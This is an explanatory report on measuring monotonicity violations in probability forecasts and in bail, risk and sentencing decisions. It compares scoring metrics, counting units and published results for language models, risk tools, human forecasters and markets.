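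In the election example, p is about 0.449. The trader makes about 1 cent if the candidate wins by at least 5% or doesn't win by at least 1%, and about 21 cents if the margin is in between. The score is the guaranteed profit, 0.0102. If a is no higher than b, the trader can't guarantee a profit and the score is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. They allow some tolerance because an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next without being worthless. They don't count smaller reversals, although these are still violations.

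#### The frequentist metric

Their second metric compares a reversal with the amount of noise that a good forecaster might have. Suppose a forecaster simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. A forecast near 50% then has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and forecasts near 0 or 100% have less. When a is above b, the score is:

v = (a − b) / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 )

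When a is not above b, the score v is zero. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. A check fails if v is above 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for this imaginary forecaster. Near 50%, a reversal of up to about 9 percentage points can pass.

The 400 simulations are an assumption, and Paleka and colleagues did not estimate the noise of any real model. If a model's errors near 50% have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example, about 10% of pairs with equal average answers would fail because of noise alone.

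#### Comparing the scores

Andrews and Sarkar use a simpler betting score, in which prices stay fixed and the trader can stake one unit in total. For a consequence check, the trader does best by betting half a unit on the wider event and half against the narrower one. This guarantees a profit of (a − b)/2, where a is the price of the narrower event and b is the price of the wider one.

| Narrower event (a) | Wider event (b) | Arbitrage metric (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails above 0.129) | Profit per unit staked |
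|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.0101 | 0.142 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0135 | 0.164 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0158 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.0571 | 0.303 | 0.05 |

The profit per unit staked is the same for any reversal of 10 points. Paleka and colleagues object to scores of this kind because the same difference can mean much more near 0 or 100%. Moving from 45% to 55% raises the odds from about 0.8 to 1.2, while moving from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8 to 99. Both of their metrics therefore penalize a reversal of 4 points between 1% and 5% more than one of 10 points between 45% and 55%. Which kind of score is better depends on how people will use the forecasts. Someone who insures against rare disasters would care about the difference between 1% and 5%, while someone who only needs to know whether an event is likely might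 not.

For small reversals, the arbitrage metric is roughly half the square of the frequentist one, so halving a reversal cuts the arbitrage score by about three-quarters. Percentage improvements on the two metrics are therefore hard to compare. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that extra training cut one model's violations on consequence checks by 67% on the arbitrage metric and 39% on the frequentist metric. If every frequentist score fell by 39%, the squares would fall by 63%, so the two figures may describe much the same improvement.

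When the questions form a single chain, such as the same event with five deadlines, the profit per unit staked equals half the largest reversal. Adding a sixth deadline can therefore raise the score but never lower it, so a tester should compare two models only on the same set of questions.

All three scores can be low for a bad reason. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that one model with almost no inconsistency was giving nearly all its answers close to 0 or 1. The paper adds a measure of how far a forecast is from a coin flip:

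1 − H(p)/H(0.5)

Here H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A forecast of 50% scores 0, 90% scores 0.53, and 0% or 100% scores 1. If the average is near 0 or 1, the model may be passing because it hardly distinguishes between the questions.

### Counting pairs, series and defendants

The same answers can produce very different violation rates, depending on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester asks 50 series of five questions, and ten of the series contain one swap between neighbouring answers. The violation rate is 20% if the tester counts series, 5% if they count neighbouring pairs (10 out of 200) and 2% if they count all pairs (10 out of 500).

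In the bail study, the model judged 78 of the 1,560 defendants (5%) inconsistently. It judged ten altered versions of each defendant, and a single violation was enough to count the defendant as inconsistent. If the model refused bail in the original case, only the five harsher versions could produce a violation, and if it granted bail, only the five milder ones could. So unless some of the original answers were undecided, the 78 defendants account for between 78 and 390 of the 15,600 pairs of original and altered cases, or 0.5% to 2.5%. Testing more versions of each defendant would tend to raise the rate per defendant even if the model stayed the same.

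The rate per defendant is the share of people who could have done better with a worse record. The rate per pair is better for comparing studies, since it depends less on how many versions each tester made. Leaving out pairs that could not have failed is still worthwhile. A model that refuses every defendant in the original cases can violate monotonicity only on the harsher versions, so including the milder ones halves its violation rate.

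The unit also affects how certain the rate is. Ten pairs from one defendant are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because they share the original answer and most of the facts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the standard correction for repeated runs on the same problem, and it applies equally well to pairs from the same defendant. With R results from each defendant and a correlation of r between them, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of:

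1 + (R − 1)r

With ten pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 15,600 pairs give about as much information as 2,800 independent ones. Resampling whole defendants or whole series when calculating the margin of error is a simple way to allow for this. Andrews and Sarkar did this with trading dates, because they had two stocks from each date.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation due to the choice of questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second kind, so a tester who asks about each of 20 defendants a hundred times still knows little about how the model would judge other defendants.

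### When to search for violations

Testers can estimate how often violations occur by sampling random pairs, but this is a poor way to find rare violations. If 300 random pairs contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one pair in 10,000 contains a violation, a tester would need about 30,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

In a directed search, the tester uses earlier answers to choose the next questions. Fluri and colleagues tried this on the chess engine Leela, looking for positions whose evaluation changed when they rotated the board. They started with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest changes, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. Random sampling found changes of more than 0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.01% of positions, while the directed search found them in 0.09%. But the search found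 changes of more than 0.05 in 8.9% of positions, compared with 15.0% for random sampling.

They also tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. When they reworded a random fact, the verdict changed only if the model's original prediction was close to 50%. When they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. Finding that fact requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

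For bail decisions, a tester without such access could start with defendants for whom repeated answers are split between yes and no, since a small change is most likely to reverse those answers. The tester would then make each record slightly worse, keep the versions that move the answers furthest towards release, and alter those again. Every new version must still be worse than the original under dominance. It should also be believable, because the search can drift towards implausible cases, such as an 18-year-old with 40 juvenile charges.

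Searching through many noisy answers tends to pick out reversals that arose by chance. The largest reversal among 10,000 pairs is probably large partly because of random error, so the tester should ask both questions again several times and judge the pair only by the new answers.

A directed search makes sense when random sampling finds few or no violations, or when even one violation would be a reason not to use the model. Its results should not be used as a violation rate, because the search targets cases that are likely to fail. Measuring how often violations would affect ordinary defendants still requires a random sample of them.

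## Violations found in language-model forecasts

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested the March versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on their 50 questions about records and running totals, asking each question for five years between 2025 and 2040. Both models are long out of date, so the results are a historical baseline and provide little evidence about current models. A series counts as a strong violation if its rank score is above 0.2.

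| Model | Temperature | Series with a strong violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 13 of 50 (26%) | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 6 of 50 (12%) | 0.11 |

One forecast three places out of position is enough for a strong violation, but one two places out is not, so these percentages leave out smaller mistakes. A model that put five different forecasts in a random order would produce a strong violation 83% of the time and score 0.5 on average. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo was therefore roughly halfway between a perfect order and a random one.

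Fifty series is a small sample. If these questions are typical of their kind, GPT-4's 16% failure rate is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 28%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 42% is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 56%. GPT-4 also helped write some of the questions. Fluri and colleagues expect a model to do better on questions like those it would write itself, so GPT-4's failure rate on other questions may be higher.

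The researchers conclude that temperature had no significant effect. The difference between the two settings is only two series for GPT-4 but eight for GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the researchers took the median of three answers at temperature 0 and of six at 0.5. The three answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so their median is hardly better than any one of them, while the errors in six varied answers can partly cancel out. This may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo did better at 0.5.

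The worked example in the prompt, which adds a yearly rate to a current total, suggests how a model can forecast a lower total for a later year. Using the same total and rate every time would prevent this, but the model answers each question in a separate session and may choose different figures. Its forecasts can then conflict even if each looks reasonable by itself. For example, it might start from 44 climbers in 2021 and add 2.5 a year, which gives 71.5 for 2032. When asked about 2036, it might start from 40 and add 2 a year, which gives 70.

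GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo much more on some consistency checks than on others. At temperature 0, strong violations fell from 53% to 11% on questions about an event and its opposite, partly because GPT-3.5-turbo often missed the word "not". Strong violations fell only from 69% to 59% on a check based on Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other. At temperature 0.5, GPT-4 did worse on that check than GPT-3.5-turbo. A better score on monotonicity is therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities are consistent in more complicated ways.

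### A series that noise does not easily explain

Fluri and colleagues plotted four of GPT-4's series, three of which moved in the wrong direction at some point. A box plot for each year shows the range of the model's six answers, with any outliers marked separately. In some of the series, a line that never moved in the wrong direction could still pass through all five ranges, so random variation might explain the reversal in the medians.

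In one series, no such line existed. For a total that should grow, this happens only if the whole range for some earlier year lies above the whole range for a later one. If there were no outliers, all six answers for the earlier year were higher than all six for the later year.

Noise can produce this result, but rarely. If both sets of six answers came from the same distribution, all six answers in one set would fall on the wrong side of all six in the other once in 924 times. Fifty series of five years contain 500 pairs of years, so a model whose forecasts did not change with the year would produce about one such pair in every two tests of this size. Forecasts that tend to move in the right direction would produce fewer. The series is therefore some evidence of a stable inconsistency in GPT-4, but not strong evidence, because it is only one example out of 50 series.

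### Nested questions about events in 2024

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Paleka and colleagues tested pairs of nested events instead of five-year series. They started with two sets of questions. The first had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that passed a quality screen and were due to resolve between May and mid-August 2024. The second had 1,000 questions about events in July and August 2024, which a language model wrote from news articles. Because articles report what happened, most questions written from them would resolve yes. The researchers therefore had the model change key names and places in some of these questions.

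GPT-4o then wrote related questions to form the pairs and screened the pairs for faulty implications. The final test had 200 pairs from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. All the events took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, failed 27% of the pairs from the forecasting sites and 18% of those from the news. On the arbitrage metric, a pair counts as a failure if its probabilities are in the wrong order by at least about 10 percentage points near 50%, or by a smaller margin near 0 or 100%. On a separate check that two wordings of the same question get the same probability, o1-mini failed 56% and 53%, respectively.

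#### Why a one-sided check catches less

The lower violation rates on nested questions do not show that o1-mini handled implication better than rewording. Two wordings of a question fail if their answers are far apart in either direction, while a nested pair fails only if the narrower event gets a much higher probability than the broader one. If a model treated nested questions as rewordings of each other, about half of its large disagreements would still pass.

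A real difference between the two events hides more disagreements. Suppose that the difference between a model's two answers varies with a standard deviation of 17 points, and that a reversal of 10 points counts as a failure. With these figures, 56% of reworded pairs would fail, as o1-mini's did on the questions from the forecasting sites. The failure rate for nested pairs depends on how much higher the model rates the wider event on average:

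| Average gap in favour of the wider event | Nested pairs that fail |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28% |
| 5 points | 19% |
| 10 points | 12% |
| 20 points | 4% |

The model is equally erratic in every row, so a tester who chose only widely separated events, such as reaching the group stage and winning the tournament, could report a low violation rate for a very unreliable forecaster.

Running the same calculation in reverse on o1-mini's results gives an estimate of how much higher it rated the wider event. If its answers to nested questions varied as much as its answers to reworded ones, the average gap was less than 1 point in pairs from the forecasting sites and about 5 points in pairs from the news. It would then have rated the narrower event higher, by any amount, in about half of the first set and two-fifths of the second, before allowing for ties. These estimates are rough because nested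 questions differ from each other more than two wordings of one question do. The answers o1-mini gave to them may therefore have varied more, in which case the true gaps would be larger.

Some of the failures may also be due to flaws in the test. If GPT-4o's screening missed an exception to an implication, a model that noticed the exception could have failed the check with two sensible answers.

Paleka and colleagues ran the same checks on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and o1-preview. They gave o1-preview only 50 sets of questions per check because of its cost. With a sample that small, a failure rate of 27% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so small differences between o1-preview and the other models could easily be due to chance.

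### Stronger evidence and lower probabilities

A more recent result suggests that newer models break monotonicity about as often as the older ones did. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) mainly studied whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones, but they also tested five models on two rules of probability.

The first rule is that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. This is a consequence check, because "A and B" implies A. The second test, which they call "dose-response", uses ladders of evidence. Each ladder has four steps, and the evidence for or against an outcome gets stronger at each step, so the probability should keep moving in the same direction. The test has 96 questions, which makes 24 ladders and 72 pairs of neighbouring steps. These are the results in English:

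| Model | Errors on "A and B" | Reversals on the evidence ladders | Reversed pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% | 24 |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% | about 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% | 21 |

Cho and Koshiyama argue that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant corrects single-step errors more easily than errors in "multi-step monotonic reasoning". But their prompt template presents each question in a separate message. A model that sees one step of a ladder at a time only has to give four sensible estimates, rather than update its estimate three times in a row, so the number of steps does not obviously make the task harder.

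The two columns of percentages also measure different kinds of relation. The rule about "A and B" is hard, meaning it has no exceptions. Strengthening the evidence usually gives a soft relation, because a fact that helps in one way can hurt in another. Suppose the steps of a ladder give a student 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours of revision for an exam. A forecaster might reasonably think that a student who needs 40 hours is struggling with the course, and so give that student a lower chance of passing than one who revises for 20.

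The errors on "A and B" also come from a test with only ten sets of questions. The rates for individual models and languages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons for each model. A model that made no errors in 20 comparisons could still have a true error rate of up to 14%.

#### Whether the ladders point the right way

A model that put each ladder in a random order would reverse half of the neighbouring pairs, so a rate of about 30% would mean that these models often cannot tell stronger evidence from weaker. In another experiment, however, Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario. For a start-up, the encouraging sentence said that it had kept several customers through repeated contracts, and the discouraging one said that its costs were growing almost as fast as its revenue. Claude Sonnet's average estimate was 25.8 points higher with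 an encouraging sentence than with a discouraging one, yet the same model reversed a third of the pairs on the ladders. The steps of the ladders may be much smaller, but the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on the ladder questions.

The five models' totals are also suspiciously similar. The models differ in size, come from three companies and make forecasts that range from optimistic to pessimistic, yet each reversed between 20 and 24 pairs. If each model had an independent 30% chance of reversing each pair, the gap between the highest and lowest totals would typically be about nine, and it would be four or less about one time in 13. The totals would be closer if the models all failed on the same pairs, which would happen if those pairs were faulty.

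One possible fault is that the scoring counted a rise in probability as correct on some ladders where the evidence should lower it. A model that judged such a ladder perfectly would be marked wrong on all three of its pairs. With seven such ladders out of 24, a perfect model would have a reversal rate of 29.2%, and with eight it would have 33.3%. The reversal rates of three of the five models match one of these figures exactly. This may be a coincidence, and nothing Cho and Koshiyama report shows that they made this mistake.

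Cho and Koshiyama tested three of the models in ten languages and found average reversal rates of 30.3% for Haiku, about 35% for Sonnet and 36.9% for Gemini. The lowest rate in any one language was 26%, for Haiku in Arabic, and the highest was 47%, for Gemini in Japanese. They take the small differences between languages as a sign that the violations come from the model. A faulty ladder would also produce similar failures in every language, because translating a question does not change its expected direction.

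The questions and answers could show whether wrong directions or noise explain the reversal rate, but *OptimismBench* (2026) prints none of the ladders. It describes all 3,870 items as released, though its Hugging Face listing linked to no dataset in early August 2026. If wrong directions explain the rate, the same ladders will fail in every model, usually at all three steps. If noise explains it, the reversals will be scattered across the ladders, mostly where neighbouring steps are nearly equal. Until someone checks, the 28–33% rate is weak evidence about how current models respond to evidence, and it should not be compared with the failure rates for deadlines or nested events as if it measured the same thing.

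#### The main experiment and what it means for question wording

In the main part of their benchmark, Cho and Koshiyama described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 of the models, they added up to more than that, by between 4.2 and 16.6 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they fell short of 100% by an average of 5.1 and 7.7 points, respectively.

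This bias can create or hide a violation when the two questions in a pair are framed differently. Suppose the narrower question asks whether a student will pass with distinction, and the tester gets the chance of passing at all by asking how likely the student is to fail and subtracting the answer from 100%. A model with a 13-point bias, such as GPT-5.4-mini, may give an inflated figure for distinction, while the subtraction gives a lower one for passing. Distinction could then come out as more likely than passing, even though the model would have ordered the two correctly if both questions had asked about success. With Opus or Sonnet, the same mix of framings could hide a real violation. The tester can avoid both problems by framing the two questions the same way.

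The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. For example, all the models repeated the figure when told that a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants. A monotonicity check would therefore mostly test whether a model can copy numbers if its prompts state the relevant rates.

### Agents that research their answers

The models in these experiments answered from memory or a short description, but many forecasting systems now search for information first. FutureSearch, a company that builds such systems, has compared nine research agents on questions that had already resolved, using a frozen copy of the web so that the agents could not look up the results. The agent read dozens of pages for each forecast, which took several minutes and cost about a dollar. The agents' models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

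FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that frontier agents "rarely fail" logical checks such as the consequence check outright, and that these checks catch only very bad forecasters. This is the most recent result, but FutureSearch does not publish the failure rate, the number of pairs it examined, or the size of reversal it counted as a failure. By the standard in the table above, even an erratic agent would rarely fail if most of the pairs were far apart.

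Even so, some of the improvement is plausible. An agent that looks up the current sprint record or the number of Everest climbers will start from similar figures each time it forecasts, which removes the cause of error in the invented climbing example. But it still has to choose a rate of growth in each session.

The weaker result comes from systems that do not research their answers. In 2026, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave conflicting probabilities in separate sessions of Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, which used ranges of stock returns instead of world events. Together with FutureSearch's claim, this suggests that violations have become much less common in the best systems but still occur in models that people use.

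FutureSearch also gives an example of a pair of forecasts that passes a monotonicity check but is still absurd. An agent puts the chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it will invade Austria at 7%. The pair passes because Austria is one of those countries and has the lower probability. But the two forecasts imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, there is an 87.5% chance (7 divided by 8) that it will invade Austria.

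FutureSearch prefers to measure this looser kind of inconsistency. It uses a reviewing model to adjust an agent's forecasts until they fit together, and measures how far they move. The nine agents' forecasts moved by between 0.96 and 2.04 points per question. These figures are not violation rates, because the reviewing model's judgments of plausibility determine most of the changes.

### How people do on similar questions

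People also find it hard to keep probabilities in order. *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a test of whether forecasters take the time frame into account. Forecasters estimated the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. "Superforecasters", the people with the best records in Tetlock's forecasting tournament, gave 15% and 24%.

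Both groups pass a monotonicity check, since neither gave a lower estimate for the longer period. But the ordinary forecasters hardly distinguished between the two periods, giving a 40% chance over three months and 41% over six. If the risk were the same in both halves of the six months, their three-month estimate would imply 64% over six. The superforecasters' three-month estimate of 15% would imply 28%, and their six-month estimate was close to that. The risk need not have been constant, but a one-point rise would be justified only if the risk almost vanished after three months.

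The test reports only group averages. When an average rises by a single point, many individuals may hold conflicting judgments, or would if asked about both periods. The estimates for o1-mini on questions from the forecasting sites show a similar pattern. On average, the model gives the wider event almost no extra probability, and in many cases it gives the wider event a lower probability.

Professional forecasters, even as a group, can judge a narrower event more likely than a broader one that includes it. In a study reported in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave higher estimates. An invasion supplies a reason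 for the suspension, which makes the whole story easier to imagine.

In the same paper, 85% of the students in one test made this kind of error when both statements were in front of them. They read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Five current models had error rates between 0% and 10% on the rule about "A and B". Comparing these rates with the students' result is unfair to the students, because Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description of Linda to make the wrong answer tempting. The problem is also famous enough that it may appear many times in the models' training data.

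### Why markets keep deadlines in order

Prediction markets can correct violations in a way that individual forecasters cannot. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens by June costs 30 cents, while a contract on the same event happening by December costs 25 cents. A trader can buy the December contract and bet against the June one for 70 cents, spending 95 cents in total.

If the event happens by June, the December contract pays $1. If it does not, the bet against June pays $1, and the December contract may still pay another $1. Either way, the trader gains at least 5 cents. Such purchases push the December price up and the June price down until the profit is gone.

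Traders stop correcting a reversal when the profit no longer covers their costs. If fees come to 6 cents, the 5-cent reversal in the example can last indefinitely. So can a large reversal if hardly anyone is offering contracts at the displayed prices. Prices that appear to violate monotonicity may also be legitimate if the two contracts use different sources to decide whether the event took place. A tester comparing a model with a market should therefore use the prices at which someone could trade, after fees, and read the rules of both contracts.

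Even then the comparison favours the market, because its traders can see both prices at once, while a model that answers each question in a separate session can't compare its answers. The model's nearest human equivalent is a set of forecasters who each see only one deadline, as in the test with the two groups of professionals.

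## Violations found in bail, risk and sentencing decisions

Before Fluri and colleagues asked a language model about bail, Christakis and colleagues tested two much simpler models on a similar task. They trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the COMPAS data to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. One of their rules was that the predicted risk should not go down if a defendant's number of felonies goes up and nothing else changes.

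To find violations of one rule, a program picked a random defendant from the test data, added between one and ten felonies (up to a limit of 20), and compared the predictions before and after the change. There were 12 rules covering six facts, with each fact made worse in one rule and milder in another. The program ran 5,000 tests per rule and ran the full set ten times, with different random choices each time. The table gives the average number of distinct violations per 5,000 tests.

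| Fact changed | Network, made worse | Network, made milder | Tree, made worse | Tree, made milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Being a repeat offender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Being a violent repeat offender | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The counts leave out duplicates, so they give only a minimum violation rate. When the program added misdemeanours, the network failed at least 12% of the tests.

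The counts also depend heavily on how the program changed the records. Adding and removing misdemeanours test the same relation, since a record with two and a record with five form the same pair whichever was the original. But adding them exposed about 150 times as many distinct violations in the network, probably because most real defendants have few misdemeanours. Removing some therefore produces few distinct pairs, all similar to the training data, while adding several produces records unlike any in that data.

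Neither model violated the rules about being a repeat offender, but this is weak evidence in their favour, because repeat-offender status almost never affected their predictions.

### GPT-3.5-turbo's bail decisions

The bail study published results for only one language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. For its 1,560 defendants, the table shows outright switches between yes and no separately from the total violations. It also gives estimates of how many of the 15,600 pairs of original and altered cases were in the wrong order, again assuming that no original answer was "undecided".

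| Temperature | Violations counted | Defendants | Share of defendants | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 78 | 5.00% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 0 | Switches between yes and no | 10 | 0.64% | 0.06–0.32% |
| 0.5 | All | 21 | 1.35% | 0.13–0.67% |
| 0.5 | Switches between yes and no | 2 | 0.13% | 0.01–0.06% |

Depending on what the tester counts, the violation rate at temperature 0 can therefore be 5% or less than a tenth of 1%.

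The paper's main text describes all 78 violations as refusals that changed when the record got worse, but the appendix shows that some were approvals that changed when the record got milder. In three of the ten outright switches, the model refused bail in the original case and granted it when the record was worse. In the other seven, it granted bail in the original case and refused it when the record was milder. Both kinds break the same rule, but only the first fits the description of a defendant who could have got bail by committing another crime.

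The other 68 violations at temperature 0 involved "undecided". How much they matter depends on what a court would do with that answer. If the court treated "no" as final but sent undecided cases to a judge, a man with a worse record could get a hearing that a man with a better record was denied. If a judge decided every case, the difference would matter much less. Some of the 68 would no longer count as violations if "undecided" were ranked equal to "no", but the published figures do not show how many.

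Violations fell at the higher temperature, which is surprising because more random answers should produce more accidental reversals. If Fluri and colleagues took the median of more answers at temperature 0.5 than at 0, as they did for forecasts, that may explain part of the fall.

With only ten switches, the true rate at temperature 0 on similar defendants could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.2%. Fluri and colleagues argue that even one case in which a defendant would be better off with more crimes is unacceptable in a real court. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a model, but the violations were still uncommon.

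### Whether a short description makes consistency easy

GPT-3.5-turbo did much better on bail than on forecasting, where 42% of its series contained a strong violation at temperature 0. Fluri and colleagues think this is probably because the bail prompt contains only a few facts, which lets the model apply simple rules. The prompt gives the defendant's sex and age, the charge and its grade, and three totals of past crimes or charges.

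A simple rule can be consistent. One rule for the COMPAS data predicts reoffending for everyone aged 18 to 20, for those aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It never rates a younger person with more prior offences as lower risk than an older person with fewer.

But a short list of facts does not guarantee that a model will use a simple rule. Christakis and colleagues' network also worked from such a list, and it failed at least one in eight tests when the program added misdemeanours. GPT-3.5-turbo may have done better because it had learned from ordinary text that a longer record counts against a defendant, whereas the network had to learn this from the data. The bail study also made smaller changes to each record, so it rarely produced the extreme cases on which the network may have failed.

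The form of the answer may matter as much as the number of facts. Suppose a model would give one defendant an 80% chance of deserving bail and a defendant with a worse record 85%. A tester who asks for percentages would find a violation, but one who asks for yes or no would get yes for both defendants and find none. The forecasting tests used numerical answers, so they could expose small reversals that a yes-or-no bail decision would hide.

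The bail results also don't include how many defendants the model released, so the violation rate may be low partly because the model gave nearly all of them the same answer.

A tester could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The tester could keep the same short description but ask for a percentage instead of yes or no, to see how much inconsistency the coarse answers hide. A second test could put the same facts into a case file of several pages, to see whether a longer description makes the model less consistent.

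### Later studies of language models

No one appears to have repeated the bail test on a current model, or to have published how often current models recommend a shorter sentence for a larger theft or a worse injury. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use language models to decide criminal cases, but they measure other things.

A common measure is agreement with real decisions. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of how well models write Chinese criminal judgments, compares each predicted sentence with the court's. It also checks whether the model identifies mitigating facts, such as a confession or compensation paid to the victim.

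A model can come close to the recorded sentences and still put them in the wrong order. Suppose courts gave 24 months for one theft and 26 months for a larger one. A model that predicts 26 and 24 is off by two months each time, but it has reversed the order. Scoring can also ignore the size of a mistake. If the court imposed life imprisonment, *ChJGBench* gives a score of zero whether the model predicted six months or 20 years.

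Other studies alter the cases, which is closer to what a monotonicity check needs. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeats an experiment on mock jurors using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The cases concern sexual assault, and the number of allegations is one of the facts that varies. Cases can be ranked by this number, but only loosely. More allegations usually strengthen a case, though a juror might suspect that the accusers had influenced one another. The verdict also depends on whether the evidence is convincing, not only on how serious the alleged conduct is.

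*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses simulated jurors, with profiles written by GPT-5.4, who choose between charges of different severity. A human expert rated the severity of each charge, with 15 as the heaviest, and the charges distinguish intentional, reckless and negligent crimes. That scale would suit a monotonicity check, but the experiment varies the group the defendant belongs to and whether the defendant makes a statement, rather than the criminal record. The model also checks each verdict against its stated reasons and replaces the verdict if the two conflict. A monotonicity test that used this method should also score the original verdicts, since the replacements could hide violations.

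*PROSE* (2026) changes guilty cases so that a defence applies. A language model looks for a small edit that would clear the defendant, such as making the act self-defence or making the defendant too young to be criminally responsible. The model is instructed to check whether the defence would cover every criminal act in the case, because a man who hit an attacker in self-defence and then stole his phone, for example, is still guilty of theft.

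A tester could use such pairs for a stricter check than monotonicity. If the edit is sound, the correct verdict changes from guilty to not guilty. A model that convicts everyone would fail this stricter check, although it would pass a monotonicity check.

Another approach is to write the order into a formal system instead of relying on the language model to keep it. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) represents the legal penalty for a crime as a range of months, and treats aggravating and mitigating facts as shifts of that range. An aggravating fact can raise the minimum, for example. The ranges then stay in order, but the sentences chosen within them may not. If an aggravating fact raises a range of 36–120 months to 60–120 months, a model could still give 100 months without the fact and 70 months with it, so a tester would need to check the sentences as well as the ranges.

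### Sentences that change with irrelevant facts

More evidence exists on how models respond to facts that should make no difference. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 1,100 Chinese court judgments to create 177,100 versions of the case facts. Each version changed a fact such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which the changed fact could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case.

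The researchers gave the versions to 16 language models in separate queries, measured how often the judgment changed, and reported widespread inconsistency across the models. Newer models were not significantly fairer than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that progress since 2023 has solved the problem, though the study dates from 2025.

This is an invariance check, so a change in either direction counts as inconsistent, and some of the changes may be noise. Hu and colleagues therefore measure bias separately, by testing whether a fact tends to push sentences the same way across many cases. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, which can happen when increases and decreases in sentences roughly cancel out.

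None of this shows how often the models would punish a lesser crime more severely, but irrelevant facts can cause reversals that a monotonicity check would miss if it changed only the seriousness of the crime. Suppose a model gives 24 months for stealing $30,000 and 26 months for stealing $60,000, and adds three months if the trial is broadcast. A tester who copies a case and changes only the amount finds no violation, because the larger theft always gets two months more. But the model gives 27 months for stealing $30,000 if the trial is broadcast, and 26 months for stealing $60,000 if it isn't. A tester can look for such reversals by making the crime more serious in one copy of a case and changing an irrelevant fact in the other.

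### Recorded risk scores

COMPAS, the commercial program whose scores ProPublica collected, seems at first to be far less consistent than any of these models. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11,671 of the program's assessments with one another, using a form of dominance. It assumed that risk rises with the number of prior offences and is higher for younger people, men, people without a partner and people whose first arrest came earlier.

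A simplified example uses only age, sex and prior offences. A 30-year-old woman with one prior offence gets a risk score of 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four gets 8. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences is between them in age and record, so her score should be between 5 and 8. A person's assessment is inconsistent if the limits set by other people's scores contradict each other or that person's score.

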